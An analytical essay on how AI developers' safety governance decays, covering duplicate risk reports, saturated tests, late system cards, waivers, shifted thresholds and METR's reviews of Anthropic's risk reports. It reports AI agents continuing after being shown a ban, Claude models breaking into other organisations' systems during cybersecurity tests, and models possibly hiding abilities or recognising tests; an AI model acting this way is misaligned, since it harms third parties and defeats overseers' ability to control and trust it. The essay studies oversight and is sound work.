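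Quoting the disclosure rule in the prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%. Quoting the ban had no effect on three of the agents, while GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time. Limited attention could explain the missing disclosures, but not why agents continued after they had seen the ban. Continuing despite a ban is the more serious failure for a safety process, because its most important rules require somebody to stop.

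Newer models have surpassed all those used in these experiments, and Arize's scores rose within a year, so the limits can change quickly. Developers also don't have to rely on an agent to remember every rule. Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate classifier to check each risky action, and is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Rules enforced this way don't add to the hundreds an agent may have to follow, but they are only as reliable as the classifier.

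### What detailed rules are good for

More detailed rules help some people, because new employees don't know which steps matter and even experienced staff forget some. A longer checklist might have stopped Anthropic's staff from leaving basic techniques out of some of their early tests.

Surgery provides better evidence. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals adopted checklists. The Ontario hospitals may have had less room for improvement, or their staff may have treated the list as paperwork. So a detailed procedure that saves lives in some hospitals may not do so when every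 hospital is required to use one.

The restaurant study is also evidence against detail being the main problem, since extra components in a rule did little harm and didn't make violations harder to fix. Shortening a rule might therefore help less than making it independent of other rules.

Rules can also protect people who want to refuse unsafe work. When a model fails a mandatory test, an engineer who objects to launching it can point to the result instead of having to win an argument with colleagues based on a bad feeling. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had no such result to point to. The public reports that Karnofsky credits with discouraging looser safeguards at Anthropic offer a weaker form of the same protection.

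This protection depends on people taking the rule seriously. If managers routinely waive 35 of an engineer's 40 checks because they are useless, refusing to waive the 36th will look like obstruction, even if that check matters. Safety clutter could therefore make refusal harder even if the rule permitting it stays the same. Developers have good reason to keep the rules that can stop a launch few and separate from routine paperwork, even if the instructions for each test are long.

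## Signs that a developer's safety governance is decaying

Safety governance can decay in two ways, which need opposite remedies. In *accumulation*, staff spend more and more time on reports and tests that no longer affect any decision, and the company should merge or drop some of them. In *erosion*, people stop following rules that still matter, or managers weaken them, and the company should enforce or restore them. A company that mistakes erosion for accumulation will cut rules it needs, while the opposite mistake will add paperwork for people who already have too much.

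Outsiders can easily confuse excessive process with neglect. If a system card comes out three weeks after a model, the writers may have had too many pages to fill, or executives may not have cared whether the card was ready. A company that holds back the model until the card is done may have a slow process, but it is still following that process.

### Duplicate reports and saturated tests

Duplication is easiest to see at Anthropic because it publishes a lot about its models. On 11 February 2026 it published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed that report in March. Later in February Anthropic published its first general risk report, which covered the same model. Anthropic concedes in the RSP that risk reports have "significant content in common with system cards".

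An outsider could measure the overlap by taking fifty findings from one document and counting how many appear in another without new analysis. Some overlap is reasonable, since the two kinds of document differ in scope. Some may also be temporary. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their work on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the RSP might later impose, and much of that work has since moved into the regular risk reports.

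A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. It becomes clutter if staff keep running it when no plausible result could change a decision. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic reported the scores for completeness and expected to drop the tests. Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview still included at least one saturated test, a set of hacking challenges called Cybench. The model solved all of them, and Anthropic warned readers that it no longer considered the test informative enough to rely on.

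Keeping such a test can make sense, because it may take few resources to run and an unexpectedly low score might reveal a faulty setup or a model that is hiding its abilities. It is more worrying if a developer has no better test to replace it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, and Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion that the risk was low.

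In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. So for Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. This avoids repeating a useless test, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it evaluates.

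### Longer system cards

Page counts are a simple way to see whether a developer's documents are growing. These are approximate lengths for Anthropic's main system cards over fourteen months:

| Model | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
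| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 210 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 |

The last card is almost six times as long as the first, but Anthropic still wrote short cards for some models. The October 2025 card for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had about 40 pages.

Much of this growth has a good reason. Newer models can do more, so there is more to test, and since May 2025 the cards have included long assessments of the models' alignment.

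It is harder to establish whether anyone uses the extra pages. Outsiders could check whether later decisions refer to a section and how long mistakes in it go uncorrected. A specialist may need only ten pages of a long card, and those may be excellent, but readers can miss the page that matters most. The Opus 4.6 card is about 210 pages long, and its judgement about automated research depended mainly on those 16 survey answers.

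### Late cards and missed deadlines

Late system cards are the easiest sign of erosion to measure, because both dates are public. Several developers released important products in 2025 before publishing a card, or without one:

| Product | Developer | Released | Card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
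| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | None | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

The companies explained some of these. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on a label that the developer chooses. Millions of people can use an experimental model, and a developer could avoid a card by not calling a capable model frontier. California's law has required a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, so late cards should now be rarer, and another late card would be stronger evidence of erosion.

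For other deadlines, an outsider can list every date a developer has promised and compare it with what happened. xAI published its finished safety framework about three months late. Anthropic published its August risk report within the six months that the RSP allows. The report described the company's models as of 15 July and came out on 14 August, 30 days later, which is the longest gap allowed. That report was still on time, but a series of reports published on the last allowed day would suggest that the staff have no time to spare.

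### Disbanded teams and waived rules

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people formed in 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described this as an ordinary reorganisation and moved the members to other work. It had also just hired a new head of preparedness, so it was still filling some safety roles. What happened to the team's duties matters more than the team's disappearance. An outsider can check who signs later safety reports and whether the company is still hiring for the same tasks, but not how much time the former members now spend on those tasks.

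Companies rarely announce waivers, in which managers let staff skip a rule in a particular case. Outsiders can look for them by comparing the safeguards a framework requires with those described in a model's system card. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had done this for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

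OpenAI may have intended this interpretation all along. But an interpretation first published after a launch has the same effect as a waiver, and it leaves no record that anyone made an exception. The company could avoid suspicion by publishing its interpretations before they affect a release.

Thresholds that change just as a model reaches them raise the same suspicion. The useful evidence is how many days passed between the change and the next affected release, and what the latest test results were at the time. Two changes at Anthropic fit this pattern. It excluded certain insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers eight days before the first release under that standard, and it removed its lower research threshold soon after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached that level. The innocent explanation is that people look closely at a rule only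 when they are about to use it.

### Safeguards that stop working unnoticed

Safety governance can also erode without anyone changing or waiving a rule. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August risk report, notes that Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still considered the risk low. The commentary also discusses a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

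Another lapse took about seven months to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, including one or more that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

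The time between a failure and its discovery is a good measure of erosion, because a rule does little if nobody notices that it has stopped working. The measure can mislead, though, because a company that never looks for old failures will appear to have none. Anthropic disclosed both of these failures itself. The fourth incident also suggests that outside reviewers can be useful before they write anything, because preparing for them makes staff look at material they had overlooked.

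### METR's review of a 186-page report

Anthropic's 186-page August risk report is a good test of whether an orderly document serves its purpose. Its analysis of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, has eight numbered claims, two of them with four numbered parts each. In February, Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe from its models very low. In the August report, it concluded that the risk as of July was low.

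In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could see Anthropic's internal version of the report but nothing else, and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

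The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model. If the safeguards had been the main reason, Anthropic could at least have tried to improve them as its models advanced.

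METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

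The structure of the report suggests one way such an argument can go wrong. According to the contents page of Anthropic's report, four lines of evidence support the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the training of the current models
- tests of the current models' alignment

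Individually, these lead only to conclusions such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so much depends on how independent they are.

Suppose someone starts by thinking a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and each of four lines of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 81 (3⁴), or a probability of about 1.2%. But if researchers can't recognise a certain kind of misalignment, all four could miss it for the same reason. They would then count as little more than one line of evidence, even if they were numbered as separate claims, and the probability would be about 25%. Anthropic lists a related problem among its limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

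The other reviews that METR has published of Anthropic's risk reports follow a similar pattern:

| Review | What METR could see | Level of risk | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research in the February report | The report and some non-public material | Agreed it was very low | Inadequate evidence |
| October 2026, misalignment in the August report | The internal report only | Agreed it was low | Far from ruling out misalignment |
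| November 2026, automated research in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed it was low | Anthropic's threshold had plausibly been crossed |

In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, which METR also reviewed.

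A correct conclusion is weak evidence that a safety report works, because good and bad arguments lead to the same conclusion when the risk is low. The difference appears only when the risk rises, and by then the developer needs a good argument.

METR's access has since improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR evaluators nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR's November review drew on much more internal data because of a high-access arrangement, although Anthropic could still redact confidential information.

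### What a yearly procedural review can detect

The yearly outside review that the RSP requires is a different exercise from METR's, because the reviewer checks adherence and not outcomes. The difference matters for the failures described above:

| Problem | Would a procedural review find it? |
|---|---|
| A risk report comes out late | Yes |
| An outside reviewer has a financial interest in Anthropic | Yes, if the reviewer asks for the records |
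| A change to the RSP is missing from its changelog | Yes, if someone compares the two texts |
| A safeguard described in a risk report has stopped working | Only if the reviewer tests it |
| Staff miscount a survey answer | Probably not |
| An argument depends on tests that a model can recognise | No |

Procedural reviews are still useful because they can catch several signs of erosion before these become habits. They are also easier to do well, since reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a report was late than on whether its reasoning was sound.

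Timing also limits them. Suppose a reviewer checks on one random day each year whether a safeguard is working. The check has a 92% chance of falling within an eleven-month failure, but only a 6% chance of falling within a three-week one. If the reviewer checks only whether staff signed a form saying the safeguard works, they could miss even the eleven-month failure.

The procedural review could also encourage accumulation, because staff who expect it have a reason to keep proof of every step, as the Norwegian shipping crews did for their auditors. And the RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, so a good review might improve the company's conduct without giving outsiders any information.

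Other outside evaluations don't fill this gap. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 to learn how much it might speed up AI research, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature because, as she argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. If so, developers need to write claims that can be shown to be false before an auditor can do much with them.

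### A scorecard for Anthropic

Critics sometimes judge a developer by compiling its worst decisions. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine things that cast doubt on Anthropic, including the rewritten RSP, a weaker framework for legal compliance, and large deals for computing power. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both lists. The two lists don't contradict each other, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety while some of its rules decay.

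The scorecard below marks each sign as present, absent or unknown. "Present" means the public record since January 2025 contains at least one clear case. "Absent" means no case is known and outsiders would probably have noticed one. "Unknown" means no case is known, but outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed one. The marks don't measure how serious a sign is.

| Sign | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
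| *Accumulation* | | |
| Duplicate reports | Present | Two risk reports covering Opus 4.6 in February 2026; overlap with system cards |
| Tests kept after they stop informing decisions | Present | Cybench, with a warning to readers |
| Growing documents that nobody uses | Unknown | System cards grew almost sixfold, but their use is hard to see |
| *Erosion* | | |
| Missed deadlines | Present | First phase of security research moved from May to September; the August risk report was on time |
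| Waivers | Unknown | No public list of exceptions |
| Late or absent system cards | Absent | No late card known for a major release |
| Disbanded safety teams | Absent | None known |
| Thresholds changed as models reach them | Present | Insider exclusion; lower research threshold removed |
| Safeguards that fail unnoticed | Present | Eleven-month classifier gap; incident found after seven months |

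Anthropic shows signs of both kinds of decay, so cutting paperwork or tightening rules across the board would be the wrong response. It could merge overlapping reports and use the time saved to check that its safeguards are still running. Its number of "present" marks isn't directly comparable with another developer's, because Anthropic discloses more than most and several of these cases are known only because it reported them.

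The company could settle most of the doubtful entries with records it may already keep:

- *Exceptions:* every waiver or new interpretation of a rule, with the person who approved it and the date it expires.
- *Tests:* the last time each test changed a decision, and how many hours it takes to run.
- *Documents:* how often staff open each section of a report, and whether they use it in a launch review.
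- *Safeguards:* when each one stopped working, and when somebody noticed.
- *Staffing:* how many people work on each safety task, including after a reorganisation.
- *Thresholds:* the test results that staff had seen when they proposed a change.
- *Procedural reviews:* the findings, and what the company did about them.

Some of these records would need redactions, especially those on safeguards, which could help an attacker. But most would be of little use to competitors. Anthropic cited concern about helping competitors when it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment.
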